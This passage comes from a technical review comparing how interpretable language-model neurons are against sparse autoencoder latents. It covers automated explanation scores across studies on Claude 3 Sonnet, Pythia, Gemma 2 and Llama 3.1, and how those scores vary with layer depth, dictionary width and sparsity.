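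Bricken and colleagues argue that this kind of weighting rewards descriptions of what a unit does not respond to. The objection is fair, and a test on 90 random tokens provides little information about a unit that rarely responds. Still, the latents' lead in automated scoring in this study depends on testing mostly on text chosen for how the units respond to it.

They also ran a test that avoids this problem. In a one-layer model, researchers can calculate fairly directly how much an active unit raises or lowers the chance of each possible next token. Claude read a unit's description and judged, for each of 100 tokens, whether the unit would make it more likely. Half were among the tokens the unit promotes most (excluding the top ten, which the explainer had seen), and the other half were random. Claude was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%.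 The medians were 74% and 53%, and a dictionary trained on a copy of the model with shuffled weights scored 50%.

The match between latents' descriptions and the tokens they promote is probably the best automated evidence in the study, because SAE training uses only the layer's activations, not their effects on the output. A latent that only reflected patterns in the text would not be expected to promote tokens that match its description.

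### Latents and other directions in the Pythia models

A few weeks before *Towards Monosemanticity* appeared, Huben, Cunningham and colleagues posted *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), a study of the small, open Pythia models. Bricken and colleagues had asked whether latents beat neurons. This study asked whether a sparse dictionary beats other ways of choosing directions in the residual stream, and it used four alternatives:

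- the default basis, meaning the individual coordinates of the residual stream
- random directions
- principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most
- independent component analysis (ICA), which finds directions whose readings are as statistically independent of each other as possible

The researchers scored 150 units of each kind with the top-and-random simulation score from OpenAI's survey. Dictionary latents averaged far higher than the alternatives, but their lead shrank with depth. In layer 4, ICA scored about as well, and in the final layer the latents were only slightly better.

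None of the four alternatives is a neuron. The coordinates of the residual stream have no nonlinear function of their own, and there is little reason to expect any one of them to represent anything in particular. The study therefore gives little evidence about neurons, but it is more useful for judging whether the advantage comes from sparse dictionaries in particular or from any sensible search for directions.

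In layer 4, ICA scored about as well as the SAE despite two disadvantages. It can't find more directions than the space has dimensions, so it can't separate all the features that superposition packs in. It also converged slowly, so the researchers fitted it to only about 4 million activations, whereas PCA got as much data as the autoencoders. Either the SAE found little that ICA missed, or the score was too crude to detect the difference.

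The scoring method may have favored random directions and the default basis. For both, the researchers replaced negative activations with zero, which leaves a typical direction active on roughly half of all tokens. Top-and-random scores can be inflated for units that are active through whole passages, so this could make the latents' lead look smaller than it is, although it doesn't explain why the lead would shrink with depth.

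Samples of 150 are also too small for fine distinctions. If scores within each group have a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error of the difference between two averages is

$$0.2 \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{150}} \approx 0.023$$

A gap smaller than about 0.05 could then be due to chance, so the slight improvement in the last layer may not be real.

### Claude 3 Sonnet

In May 2024 Anthropic repeated its comparison on a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, whose size it doesn't disclose. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active per token.

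All the earlier MLP layers add to the residual stream, so an SAE latent could be a copy of a single earlier neuron, which a search through the neurons would also have found. To check, Scaling Monosemanticity took a random subset of latents from its 1-million-latent SAE and correlated each one's activations with those of every neuron in all the preceding layers. For 82% of the latents, even the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less. Inspection by hand showed almost no similarity in meaning between latents and their best-matching neurons. The latents also didn't correlate strongly with any single coordinate of the residual stream.

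A low correlation doesn't mean that no neuron responds to what the latent responds to. Suppose a latent fires on a share $p$ of tokens, and a neuron fires on all of those tokens and others too, a share $q$ in total. If both are simply on or off, their correlation is

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{p\,(1-q)}{q\,(1-p)}}$$

When both units fire rarely, this is about $\sqrt{p/q}$, which falls to 0.3 when the neuron fires on eleven times as many tokens as the latent. At an L0 of 300 and a width of 1 million, the average latent fires on about three tokens in 10,000. A polysemantic neuron that is active on a tenth of all tokens, including all of the latent's, would have a correlation of only 0.05 with that latent. The result is therefore good evidence that most latents have no neuron devoted to the same thing, but neurons could still respond to that thing among many others, as the superposition hypothesis predicts.

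Bricken and colleagues had seen this pattern in the one-layer model. One of their latents responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens and 81% of the tokens on which the latent fires. The neuron with the most similar activations responds to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic is a small part. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who replicated their work on another one-layer model, found that 4% of the latents' directions were well explained by a single neuron and another 4% by two to ten neurons. The remaining 92% were spread over many neurons.

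A latent can differ from every neuron without being easier to describe, so Templeton and colleagues compared interpretability separately. They examined 50 random neurons and 50 random latents by hand and judged the neurons significantly less interpretable, with most active in several unrelated contexts. Their judgment was an overall impression, unlike Jermyn's blind ratings.

They then scored 100 random latents and 100 random neurons with the procedure from *Towards Monosemanticity*, using the stronger Claude 3 Opus to write the descriptions and predict the activations. Latents again scored significantly higher on average. The paper charts the two score distributions but doesn't report the averages.

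Another test measured specificity, or how well the text that activates a neuron or latent matches its description. Claude 3 Opus read the description and a passage with the activating text highlighted, then rated the match from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (the description cleanly identifies the highlighted text). Random latents scored significantly higher than random neurons from the preceding layer.

Specificity measures whether a unit fires only on text that fits its description. A latent described as "the Golden Gate Bridge" would get a perfect specificity score if it fired on a tenth of the mentions of the bridge and on nothing else. Templeton and colleagues say they found it harder to measure how reliably a unit fires on text that fits its description, because it is difficult to generate such text without bias. Huang and colleagues' retest of GPT-2 XL's best-described neurons measured both,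 but the comparison on Claude 3 Sonnet covers only specificity.

### Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B

In the first version of their paper, from October 2024, Paulo and colleagues compared neurons with dictionary latents in two open models. Llama 3.1 70B wrote the descriptions and scored them by fuzzing and detection. That version also introduces scores based on embeddings (numerical representations of text) and on the effects of changing a latent, but the neuron comparison doesn't use them.

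Most of the effort went into tuning the pipeline, using tests on more than 500 latents. Changing the settings had modest effects on the scores. On the 131,000-latent SAE for Gemma 2 9B, the median fuzzing score was 0.73 when the explainer saw 10 snippets, 0.76 with 40 and 0.75 with 60. Asking the explainer to reason step by step left the median at 0.76. Using snippets of 64 tokens instead of 32 lowered the median detection score from 0.74 to 0.70, and using the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B as both explainer and scorer lowered the fuzzing and detection medians to 0.67. Human-written descriptions scored 0.75 and 0.74, about the same as those by the 70B model, so a better explainer would probably not have raised the latents' scores by much.

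The paper illustrates the results with latents that are active at four positions in one ordinary sentence. The researchers chose them at random from those with high activations. One, described as responding to adjectives for a person's expertise, such as "experienced" and "skilled", scored 0.88 and 0.83 on the two tests. Another, whose description begins "Various nouns denoting sports, social groups, and objects", scored 0.70 and 0.57.

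Latents in the Gemma SAE had a median score of 0.76 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection. An SAE with 16,000 latents scored slightly lower, at 0.73 and 0.70. For comparison, Paulo and colleagues scored Gemma's neurons, keeping only the most active on each token. The neurons scored 0.62 and 0.59 with 32 kept per token, and 0.59 and 0.57 with 256. A randomly initialised SAE scored 0.55 and 0.54, so the neurons' scores were closer to this baseline than to those of the trained SAEs.

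In Llama 3.1 8B the gap was much wider. Latents from a residual-stream SAE scored 0.81 and 0.83, while neurons thresholded to 32 per token scored 0.55 and 0.53, no better than the randomly initialised SAE. The paper gives the width of the Llama SAEs as 262,000 in the results table and 65,000 in the list of models, but this discrepancy doesn't affect the comparison with neurons much.

In Llama, the gap between neurons and latents seems to depend little on where the latents come from. Neurons belong to the MLP, while the SAEs in most of these comparisons read the residual stream, where interpretable directions might be easier to find. But an SAE on the output of Llama's MLP scored 0.79 on both tests, nearly as high as the residual-stream SAE.

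According to the paper, unaltered neurons are only slightly better than randomly initialised SAEs, and thresholding makes them more interpretable. But its results table includes neurons only after thresholding, so it gives no figure for the first claim. The two claims are also hard to reconcile for Llama, though they fit Gemma better. If thresholding raises the scores, and Llama's thresholded neurons only match a random SAE, then its unaltered neurons must score at or below that level.

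A near-chance score for Llama's neurons is also surprising because neurons from the chat version of the same model scored well above chance on simulation in Transluce's survey, even without a fine-tuned simulator.

Differences in procedure could explain this. Choi and colleagues focused on each neuron's strongest activations and picked the best of many candidate descriptions. Paulo and colleagues wrote one description and tested it over the whole activation range, using settings chosen because they worked well for latents. Some of the gap between latents and neurons may therefore come from tuning the pipeline for latents.

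This probably doesn't explain the whole gap, at least in Gemma. Using the 8B model in both roles lowered the latents' scores more than any other change to the pipeline, but they still scored 0.67 on both tests. The thresholded neurons scored 0.62 and 0.59 with the best settings.

### The results together

| Study | Latents | Scorer and measure | Result for latents | Result for the comparison group |
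|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | One-layer transformer, MLP, 4,096 latents | Blinded human rater, median out of 14 | 12 | Neurons: 0 |
| Bricken and colleagues | Same | Claude 2, correlation of predicted and true activations | Higher | Neurons: lower |
| Bricken and colleagues | Same | Claude 2, mean accuracy on next-token effects | 0.74 | Neurons: 0.58 |
| Huben and colleagues | Pythia, residual stream | Language-model simulator, mean top-and-random simulation score | Higher in early layers | ICA level by layer 4, others nearly level in the last layer |
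| Templeton and colleagues | Claude 3 Sonnet, middle of the residual stream | Claude 3 Opus, correlation of predicted and true activations | Higher | Neurons: lower |
| Templeton and colleagues | Same | Claude 3 Opus, specificity from 0 to 3 | Higher | Neurons of the preceding layer: lower |
| Paulo and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B, residual stream, 131,000 latents | Llama 3.1 70B, median fuzzing | 0.76 | Top 32 neurons: 0.62; top 256: 0.59 |
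| Paulo and colleagues | Same | Llama 3.1 70B, median detection | 0.74 | Top 32 neurons: 0.59; top 256: 0.57 |
| Paulo and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, residual stream, 262,000 latents | Llama 3.1 70B, median fuzzing | 0.81 | Top 32 neurons: 0.55; top 256: 0.54 |
| Paulo and colleagues | Same | Llama 3.1 70B, median detection | 0.83 | Top 32 neurons: 0.53; top 256: 0.53 |

The meaningful comparison is within each row, where latents nearly always do better than neurons. This holds for human and automated scorers and across five models or model families. In all four studies the researchers had trained at least some of the dictionaries themselves, and only Jermyn's ratings were blind. But teams using different tests agreed, which makes the result hard to dismiss as one group's bias.

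### What a difference in averages shows

Sampling error is not a serious worry for the larger gaps. The middle half of the Gemma latents scored between 0.67 and 0.86 on fuzzing, and the middle half of the thresholded neurons (32 per token) between 0.54 and 0.70. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, the standard deviations are about 0.14 and 0.12. With only 100 units in each group, the standard error of the difference between the averages would be

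$$\sqrt{\frac{0.14^2 + 0.12^2}{100}} \approx 0.018$$

which is small compared with a gap of 0.14.

On the same bell-curve assumption, a random latent would score higher than a random thresholded neuron about 78% of the time in Gemma and about 97% of the time in Llama. So in Gemma, a fair number of neurons are easier to describe than a fair number of latents, and there is no reason to ignore a well-described neuron.

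The averages also count every latent equally, whether it fires on one token in a hundred or one in a million. Someone looking at which latents are active in a passage of text will see the common ones far more often. If common and rare latents score differently, the average score of the latents that person sees can differ from the average over the dictionary.

Most importantly, these studies don't vary one thing at a time. They show that a typical latent is easier to describe than a typical neuron in the same model, at least for these explainers. They can't show that latents score higher because training found the right directions, since the two groups also differ in several other ways, some of which later studies removed by matching the groups:

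- Latents fire much more rarely. Even when Paulo and colleagues kept only the 32 most active of Llama's 14,336 neurons per layer, the average neuron was still active on about one token in 450, compared with one in 2,600 for the average latent in the larger Gemma SAE.
- A dictionary has many more units than the layer has neurons, eight times as many in the one-layer transformer and more than that in the larger models.
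- Except in the one-layer transformer and in the SAE on the output of Llama's MLP, the latents come from the residual stream and the neurons from the MLP.
- Bricken and colleagues left out latents that almost never fire, and any pipeline that needs activating snippets has to do something similar. Few neurons are rare enough to drop out in this way.
- A latent's activation is never negative, while neurons in models such as Llama can take either sign.
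- All of a layer's neurons together account for everything the MLP does, and a dictionary doesn't. In the one-layer transformer, the latents recovered 79% of the MLP's contribution to predicting text, and in Claude 3 Sonnet they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations.
- Paulo and colleagues chose their prompts and settings by testing them on latents.

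## How scores change with layer depth and model size

Most of the averages so far combine units from different depths, and depth affects neurons and latents differently. In GPT-2 XL, neurons in later layers scored lower. In Gemma 2 9B, latents scored lowest in the earliest layers and stayed about level after that.

### Neurons in deeper layers and larger models

Scores in OpenAI's survey fell with depth over GPT-2 XL's 48 layers, according to both *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* and Atkinson and Feucht. Neurons in layer 10 averaged 0.147, slightly less than the 0.151 for the whole model. If every later layer scored lower still, the layers before it must have scored well above average. For instance, if layers 11 to 47 averaged 0.12, layers 0 to 9 would have to average about 0.27. The two averages may come from slightly different runs, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests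 that scores fell most steeply near the start. This fits with Lee and colleagues finding most of the highest-scoring neurons there.

A similar decline appears with a method that doesn't use a language model to write descriptions. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a review, describes a 2023 study that built a graph for each neuron of the token sequences that activate it, then measured the graph's precision and recall. Both were high in early layers and decreased gradually in later ones. The models in that study used SoLU, an activation function that discourages polysemanticity by making the neurons in a layer compete. Because the decline also appears without GPT-4, GPT-4's weaknesses can't be the whole reason for it. But a graph of token sequences is a poor way to describe a neuron that responds to a topic or a tone, so this method would also fail on late neurons if they track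 more abstract properties.

OpenAI also found that explanation scores "plummet," in Atkinson and Feucht's words, as the model under study grows. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) lists this among the limitations that Bills and colleagues acknowledged. OpenAI suggested that the method works poorly on larger models because later layers are harder to explain.

If OpenAI is right, larger models could have lower average scores only because they have more late layers. Suppose that in any model, neurons in the first 12 layers average 0.25 and neurons in all later layers average 0.10. A 12-layer model would then average 0.25 and a 48-layer model about 0.14, even though the first 12 layers score the same in both. Comparing mean scores can't distinguish this case from one where the larger model's neurons are harder to describe at every depth.

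The drop in scores with model size also doesn't always hold across different pipelines. Llama 3.1 8B has about five times as many parameters as GPT-2 XL, yet its neurons scored higher in Transluce's survey than GPT-2 XL's did under a different pipeline. This suggests that improving the pipeline can raise scores by more than model size lowers them.

### Latents in the layers of Gemma 2 9B

Paulo and colleagues scored latents from the 131,000-latent residual-stream SAEs across Gemma 2 9B, which has 42 layers. The earliest layers had lower fuzzing and detection scores than the rest, and after those layers the scores stayed constant. Each point on their curve is the median of about 300 latents. If the scores have a standard deviation of about 0.14, the standard error of such a median is

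$$1.25 \times \frac{0.14}{\sqrt{300}} \approx 0.01$$

so the test could easily miss a difference of 0.02 between two layers, but not a decline as large as the gap between Gemma's latents and its neurons.

The sparsity of the SAEs varies by layer. For example, L0 is 66 in layer 6 and 38 in layer 7. This variation is unlikely to explain the low scores in early layers, because the SAEs in layers 0 to 2 have an L0 between 30 and 36, and many later layers with similar values don't score low.

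Eight latents that Paulo and colleagues display for one sentence give an idea of what the descriptions look like at different depths:

| Layer | What the description covers | Scores on the two tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nouns for people, places, ideas or concepts | 0.68 and 0.56 |
| 0 | Nouns for sports, social groups and objects | 0.70 and 0.57 |
| 0 | Adjectives for a person's expertise | 0.88 and 0.83 |
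| 5 | Feminine third-person pronouns and related nouns | 0.95 and 0.88 |
| 5 | Pronouns that signal the start of a quotation | 0.90 and 0.82 |
| 15 | Pronouns used as subjects or objects | 0.90 and 0.70 |
| 20 | Verbs and nouns about online accounts and platforms | 0.71 and 0.75 |
| 40 | Verbs of necessity, ability or readiness | 0.63 and 0.59 |

Eight latents are too few to establish a trend, and the two lowest scores here come from the first layer and one near the last. They do show that a latent in layer 0 isn't necessarily simple. The explanation "Nouns for people, places, ideas or concepts" covers a large share of all nouns, so it is of little use to a scorer.

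### Residual stream or MLP output

Scores differ slightly depending on whether a dictionary reads the residual stream or the MLP output. In Llama 3.1 8B, Paulo and colleagues report median scores for the residual-stream SAE that are only 0.02 higher on fuzzing and 0.04 higher on detection than those for the MLP-output SAE. The two distributions overlap almost completely. Assuming the scores are roughly bell-shaped, a random residual-stream latent would outscore a random MLP-output latent only about 55% of the time on fuzzing and 58% on detection. Paulo and colleagues report the same ordering in Gemma 2 9B.

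They also compared SAEs in neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 9B, using the dictionaries with 16,000 latents. Because latents are numbered arbitrarily, they first paired each latent with its most plausible counterpart in the other layer by matching decoder directions. They then embedded the descriptions of the paired latents and measured how similar the embeddings were. The descriptions were more alike for residual-stream SAEs than for MLP SAEs.

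Each transformer layer only adds to the residual stream, so most of an SAE's input at layer 20 was already there at layer 19. The 42 points on the residual-stream curve are therefore not independent tests. Many of the latents are probably the same ones found again, with similar descriptions and so similar scores. A curve for MLP-output SAEs would test more strictly whether depth matters, because it would cover only what each layer adds.

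### Other dictionaries and other model sizes

Evidence from smaller and older models is less favourable to deep latents. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* offers two explanations for why the latents' lead in the Pythia models shrank with depth: SAEs may work less well in later layers, or later latents may be more complex and easier to describe by their effect on the output. Atkinson and Feucht describe a similar result by Singh, Hsu and colleagues, whose scores for a sparse dictionary trained on BERT, an early Google language model, got worse in later layers. Singh, Hsu and colleagues based each description on the short word sequences that activated a unit most, then scored it by how strongly the unit responded to new text written to fit the description.

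Larger open sets of dictionaries give only partial evidence about depth. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, reports human ratings and simulation scores for SAEs at layers 9, 20 and 31 of the 9B model. It found little difference between the three kinds of SAE it compared. Karvonen and colleagues ran SAEBench on Gemma Scope SAEs from the same three layers and from layers 5, 12 and 19 of the 2B model. Neither evaluation covers layers 0 to 4, so they can't confirm that the earliest latents score worse.

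Karvonen and colleagues found substantial differences between layers on other measures. For example, single latents at later layers were better at identifying labelled concepts such as a text's topic. Their automated score also has a limited range in which to show such differences. It tests each description on 14 passages, ten of them random, so a scorer that marked every passage as inactive would usually be right on ten of the 14, a score of 0.71.

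Karvonen and colleagues found that explanation scores improved with dictionary width in both the 2B and the 9B model. When they compared Gemma 2 2B with Pythia-160M, the measures that depend on labelled concepts changed most. They attribute this to the smaller model representing concepts such as professions less well. Apparent effects of model size on a dictionary's quality can therefore come from what the underlying model has learned.

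Google's successor collection, Gemma Scope 2, covers the Gemma 3 family from 270 million to 27 billion parameters (*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, 2026), so researchers can now compare sizes within one family. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) made this comparison for the labels that practitioners look up, testing whether they still hold when a text changes language, script or wording. Its main analysis covers every layer of the 27B model, with SAEs of 16,384 latents and an L0 between 10 and 20. The core pattern of results was the same in the 1B and 12B models, and in Llama 3.1 8B with the Llama Scope SAEs, which differ in width and training. This is good evidence that how labels generalise doesn't depend much on model size, but weaker evidence about average explanation scores, which could shift while the pattern stays the same.

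Scores can differ as much between models of similar size as in any of the other comparisons here. The median detection score of Paulo and colleagues' residual-stream latents was 0.09 higher in Llama 3.1 8B than in Gemma 2 9B, though the Llama dictionary was also wider. Comparing a small model from one family with a large one from another may therefore mostly measure the difference between the families.

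### Do early units track single tokens?

A common explanation for why neuron scores fall with depth is that early neurons respond to particular words, which are easy to describe, while later ones respond to context. This fits GPT-2 XL reasonably well. Falling scores alone don't confirm it, because descriptions of late neurons can fail for many other reasons. OpenAI's token-lookup baseline tests it directly. If the explanation is right, the baseline should predict early neurons well and get worse with depth.

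The account makes the wrong prediction for Gemma's latents. A latent that fires on one word should be very easy to score, since the scorer only has to look for that word, yet the earliest latents scored lowest. Early units may instead respond to groups of tokens that have little in common. Many neurons in early layers do respond to mixtures of unrelated word sequences, and a dictionary could have the same problem near the input, where the residual stream still mostly carries information about the current token. Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so a dictionary with 131,000 latents can't give each token its own latent. Some latents would have to cover several tokens, and an explainer that sees 40 snippets of unrelated words has to write something vague.

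### Are late units better described by what they do?

A description of the inputs that activate a unit leaves out how the unit affects later computation. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on periods, which could be signalling that the next word needs a capital letter or counting sentences. Near the end of the network, a unit's effect on the next token may be simpler to describe than the inputs that activate it.

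There is good evidence that some late neurons work this way. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) examined neurons that recur in separately trained copies of the same model. In the later layers, almost all of these neurons either raise or lower the probability of a related group of tokens, or promote one part of the vocabulary and suppress the other. The study also examined neurons in the last two layers that mainly change how certain the model is of its prediction, an effect that a list of promoted words would not capture. Only a small share of neurons recur between models, so the finding may not describe the typical late neuron.

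Paulo and colleagues tested the idea on latents with a measure they call intervention scoring. It works as follows:

1. Collect 40 passages in which the latent is active, from across its activation range, and cut each one off at the first token where it fires.
2. Add the latent's direction to the residual stream at that token and at every token generated afterwards.
3. Show an explainer, here Llama 3.1 8B, which next tokens became more likely in ten of the passages, and have it write a short description of what the latent promotes.
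4. For the other 30 passages, generate up to eight new tokens with and without the intervention, and measure how much more likely a scorer finds the description after reading the altered text.

For a description $z$, the score is

$$S = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\log p(z \mid i_x) - \log p(z \mid g_x)\right]$$

where $g_x$ is the text that the model normally generates from passage $x$ and $i_x$ is the text it generates under the intervention. A strong enough push makes any direction look interpretable, because the model starts repeating the same few words. Paulo and colleagues therefore adjust each intervention until it shifts the next-token probabilities by a fixed amount, and only compare scores at the same amount. They also run the test on random directions and with descriptions shuffled between latents.

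At layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, the SAE's latents had higher intervention scores than random directions, especially under stronger interventions, and their descriptions scored higher than shuffled ones. Many latents with poor fuzzing scores had effects that the explainer could describe, and fuzzing and intervention scores had a slight negative correlation. One latent makes the model produce words associated with reputation. Its ordinary description had a detection score of only 0.6, because the latent fires where the next words are likely to be about reputation, and those passages have no simple property in common.

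Average intervention scores rose in later layers. Paulo and colleagues think this is because later layers are closer to the output. That can't be the only reason, since random directions in the same layers had no describable effect. But distance from the output makes scores hard to compare between layers, because a latent in layer 5 acts through more than 30 further layers, and eight generated tokens may not show its effect. Measures based on removing latents have the opposite problem. Karvonen and colleagues found that removing a latent at the token where it fires has no effect in late layers, because the model has already moved the information to the final token. Paulo and colleagues avoid this by intervening at the final token.

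These results support the view that input descriptions miss something about late latents. But fuzzing and detection scores stay level with depth, so the results don't show that inputs describe late latents poorly on average. The view could still explain the decline in neuron scores, but checking this would require running the intervention test on neurons layer by layer.

### Are the snippets too short?

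Paulo and colleagues show the explainer 32 tokens at a time and acknowledge that this makes complex latents harder to identify. They found little sign that it matters for the typical latent, since 16-token snippets gave median scores of 0.75 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, almost the same as with 32. If short snippets hid what deep units respond to, Gemma's later latents should have scored worse than its middle ones, but they didn't. Scores for GPT-2 XL's neurons fell with depth even though OpenAI used 64-token excerpts, so snippet length probably doesn't explain why the two trends differ.

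Short passages may have a larger effect on which latents get a score. On the 256-token passages that Paulo and colleagues used, 15% of Gemma's latents never fired, compared with 5% on passages of 1,024 tokens, the length used to train the SAEs. About a tenth of the dictionary therefore seems to need longer passages to fire, and this group probably includes any latent that depends on distant context. The pipeline leaves these latents out, so they can't lower the average score, which could stay level across layers even if there are more of them in later layers.

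### Why the two trends can differ

A model's neurons are fixed when its training ends, and in GPT-2 XL their sparsity can vary from layer to layer. Researchers train a new dictionary for each layer, so they can choose its sparsity, and it can learn different directions at each depth. If deep layers still contain directions that are easy to describe but spread them over more neurons, the neurons' scores will fall while the latents' scores stay level.

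Neuron scores also describe what each MLP adds, while scores for residual-stream latents describe everything accumulated up to that point. Latents in an MLP dictionary might behave more like neurons, and *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues that many transcoder latents are effectively neurons. The two curves also come from different models and use different kinds of score. They don't contradict each other, but subtracting one from the other would not show how much better latents score than neurons at each depth.

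Each curve also mixes the units' quality with the explainer's skill. Write the average score in layer $\ell$ as

$$s_\ell = q_\ell \, e_\ell$$

where $q_\ell$ is the score that the best possible short descriptions would get, and $e_\ell$ is the fraction of it that the explainer and scorer achieve. A sweep with a fixed explainer measures only $s_\ell$. If the score falls from 0.24 to 0.12, the units may have become half as easy to describe, or the explainer may have become half as good at recognising what they respond to. In a sweep over model sizes, the explainer's advantage over the model it describes shrinks as well.

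Repeating the sweep with a stronger explainer would help show why scores decline in later layers. If late layers gained more than early ones, the weaker explainer caused part of the decline. Equal gains would suggest that the units themselves are harder to explain, though both explainers could be missing the same unfamiliar concepts. OpenAI's search for well-described directions showed that GPT-4 could describe some of what layer 10 of GPT-2 XL contains. Repeating that search in layer 40, near the end of the network, would show whether GPT-4 can still do so where neurons score worse.

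## How scores change with dictionary width, sparsity and firing frequency

Researchers set a dictionary's width before training, and they set its L0 either directly or through the sparsity penalty. Width and L0 together determine the average firing frequency, so at the same L0, latents in a dictionary eight times as wide fire one-eighth as often on average. Varying width at constant L0 therefore also changes firing frequency, which itself affects scores.

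### Wider dictionaries score higher

Paulo and colleagues scored Gemma 2 9B dictionaries of two sizes, and the median scores were slightly higher with 131,000 latents than with 16,000, by 0.03 on fuzzing and 0.04 on detection. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped, a random latent from the wider dictionary scores higher than a random latent from the narrower one only about 56% of the time on either test. Sparsity probably didn't cause the gap, because L0 was between 30 and 69 in every layer for both sizes.

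Karvonen and colleagues ran a more controlled sweep for SAEBench. They trained dictionaries with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents on one middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and one of Pythia-160M, using seven training methods and aiming for six L0 values between 20 and 640. They trained every dictionary on the same 500 million tokens in the same order. Explanation scores generally rose with width for all seven methods.

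Scores kept rising with width, up to a million latents, when they scored the *Gemma Scope* dictionaries. But Google also trained the wider dictionaries on more text, using 4 billion tokens for the 16,000-latent dictionaries, 16 billion for the million-latent ones and 8 billion for the rest. The extra text is unlikely to explain the whole rise, since scores also rose when Karvonen and colleagues held the amount of text constant. More data also seems to help only a little. In one set of runs in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), raising the data budget from 5 million to 50 million increased the explanation score from 0.659 to 0.671.

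Karvonen and colleagues tested whether a small group of latents captures a whole concept and nothing else. Wider dictionaries did worse on this test, except in the Matryoshka SAE, which learns broad and narrow latents together. So in most designs, a larger dictionary makes each latent easier to describe but concepts harder to isolate in a small group of latents.

### Splitting and absorption

Two mechanisms probably explain much of this. The simpler one is feature splitting, in which several specific latents in a wide dictionary replace one broad latent in a smaller dictionary. For example, a latent for mathematics might split into latents for algebra, geometry and statistics. Each of these is easier to describe, so the average explanation score rises, but anyone who wants to find or remove "mathematics" has to collect all of the narrower latents.

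Feature absorption is less obvious. It can happen whenever one concept implies another, as "India" implies "Asia". You might expect a dictionary to learn one latent for each and fire both on the word "India". The training loss favours a different arrangement. Suppose the model represents "Asia" by a direction $b$ and "India" by a perpendicular direction $a$, both of length 1, so that the activation on the word "India" is $x = a + b$. With one latent for each direction, both fire with activation 1:

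$$x = 1 \cdot a + 1 \cdot b, \qquad \lVert h \rVert_0 = 2, \quad \lVert h \rVert_1 = 2$$

The dictionary could instead have a latent that points along the combined direction:

$$x = \sqrt{2} \cdot \frac{a + b}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad \lVert h \rVert_0 = 1, \quad \lVert h \rVert_1 \approx 1.41$$

Both reconstructions are exact and use two latents in total, but the second has a smaller sparsity penalty on every token that mentions India. In the second, the "Asia" latent must not fire on "India", so it becomes a latent for "Asia, except India". A wider dictionary has more latents available for specific concepts, which creates more opportunities for absorption.

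Real exceptions can be arbitrary. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a latent for words starting with S that fires on 95% of such words and misses the other 5% for no visible reason. They measure absorption with this first-letter task. They train a linear probe to read a token's first letter from the residual stream, then find the main latents for that letter. On tokens where the main latents account for less of the probe's reading than they should, they compute

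$$\frac{\sum_{i \in \text{abs}} a_i \, d_i \cdot p}{\sum_{i \in \text{abs}} a_i \, d_i \cdot p + \sum_{i \in \text{main}} a_i \, d_i \cdot p}$$

where $p$ is the probe's direction, $a_i$ is a latent's activation, $d_i$ is its decoder direction, and "abs" stands for the other latents that supply the missing part. If the main latents contribute 1 and the others contribute 3, the score is 0.75. All other tokens count as 0. The average got worse with width for every design, though only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs.

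Absorption barely lowers explanation scores. If the "Asia, except India" latent is described as "Asian countries" and "India" is one token in every 10,000, about 0.3% of random 32-token snippets contain "India". A detection test with 100 random negatives then has a 27% chance of including at least one of them, and misjudging one lowers the score by 0.005. The activating half of the test can't reveal the problem, because it only contains text on which the latent fires.

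Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, looked for missing activations directly, without using descriptions of the latents. They showed GPT-4.1-mini 15 snippets that activate a latent, had it write ten similar texts, and defined the latent's sensitivity as the share of those texts that activated it. Average sensitivity fell with width in the Gemma Scope dictionaries between 65,000 and a million latents, and in seven SAE designs overall.

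A low value could just mean that GPT-4.1-mini wrote poor imitations, so Tian and colleagues had people compare 62 imitations that had failed to activate a latent with snippets that had activated it. The raters called 79% of the failed imitations indistinguishable from the latent's real examples, compared with 83% of held-out real examples. In a million-latent dictionary, only 82 (6%) of the 1,347 latents with an explanation score of at least 0.9 fired on half or fewer of the imitations, so most well-described latents passed this test. But the human check covered only latents with high scores, and the test excluded many latents in advance.

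### Sparser dictionaries and the range from 50 to 150

Karvonen and colleagues plotted each measure against L0 from 20 to about 1,000, a much wider range than usual. Lower L0 often helped human interpretability, while higher L0 gave better reconstruction and less absorption. Earlier work had found the most interpretable latents at L0 values between 20 and 200. Karvonen and colleagues recommend an L0 between 50 and 150 as a compromise among all the measures, so this isn't the range in which latents are easiest to describe.

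*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* covers dictionaries well outside that range, with between about 1,000 and 2,000 latents active per token (L0). Their SAEBench explanation scores lie between 0.66 and 0.70 and didn't improve steadily as L0 fell. For example, a dictionary with an L0 of 1,274 scored 0.695, while one with an L0 of 1,077 scored 0.661.

The recommended L0 range also implies a different firing frequency at each width. At an L0 of 100, the average latent fires on one token in 41 in a dictionary of 4,096 latents and on one in 10,500 in a dictionary of about a million. If descriptions depend on how selective a latent is, then fixing L0 across widths doesn't hold the relevant property constant.

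### Latents that fire on almost everything

Across many SAEs, *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* found that typically 0.02–0.04% of latents fire on more than 90% of inputs, but the share was as high as 10.18% in one SAE trained on a Pythia model.

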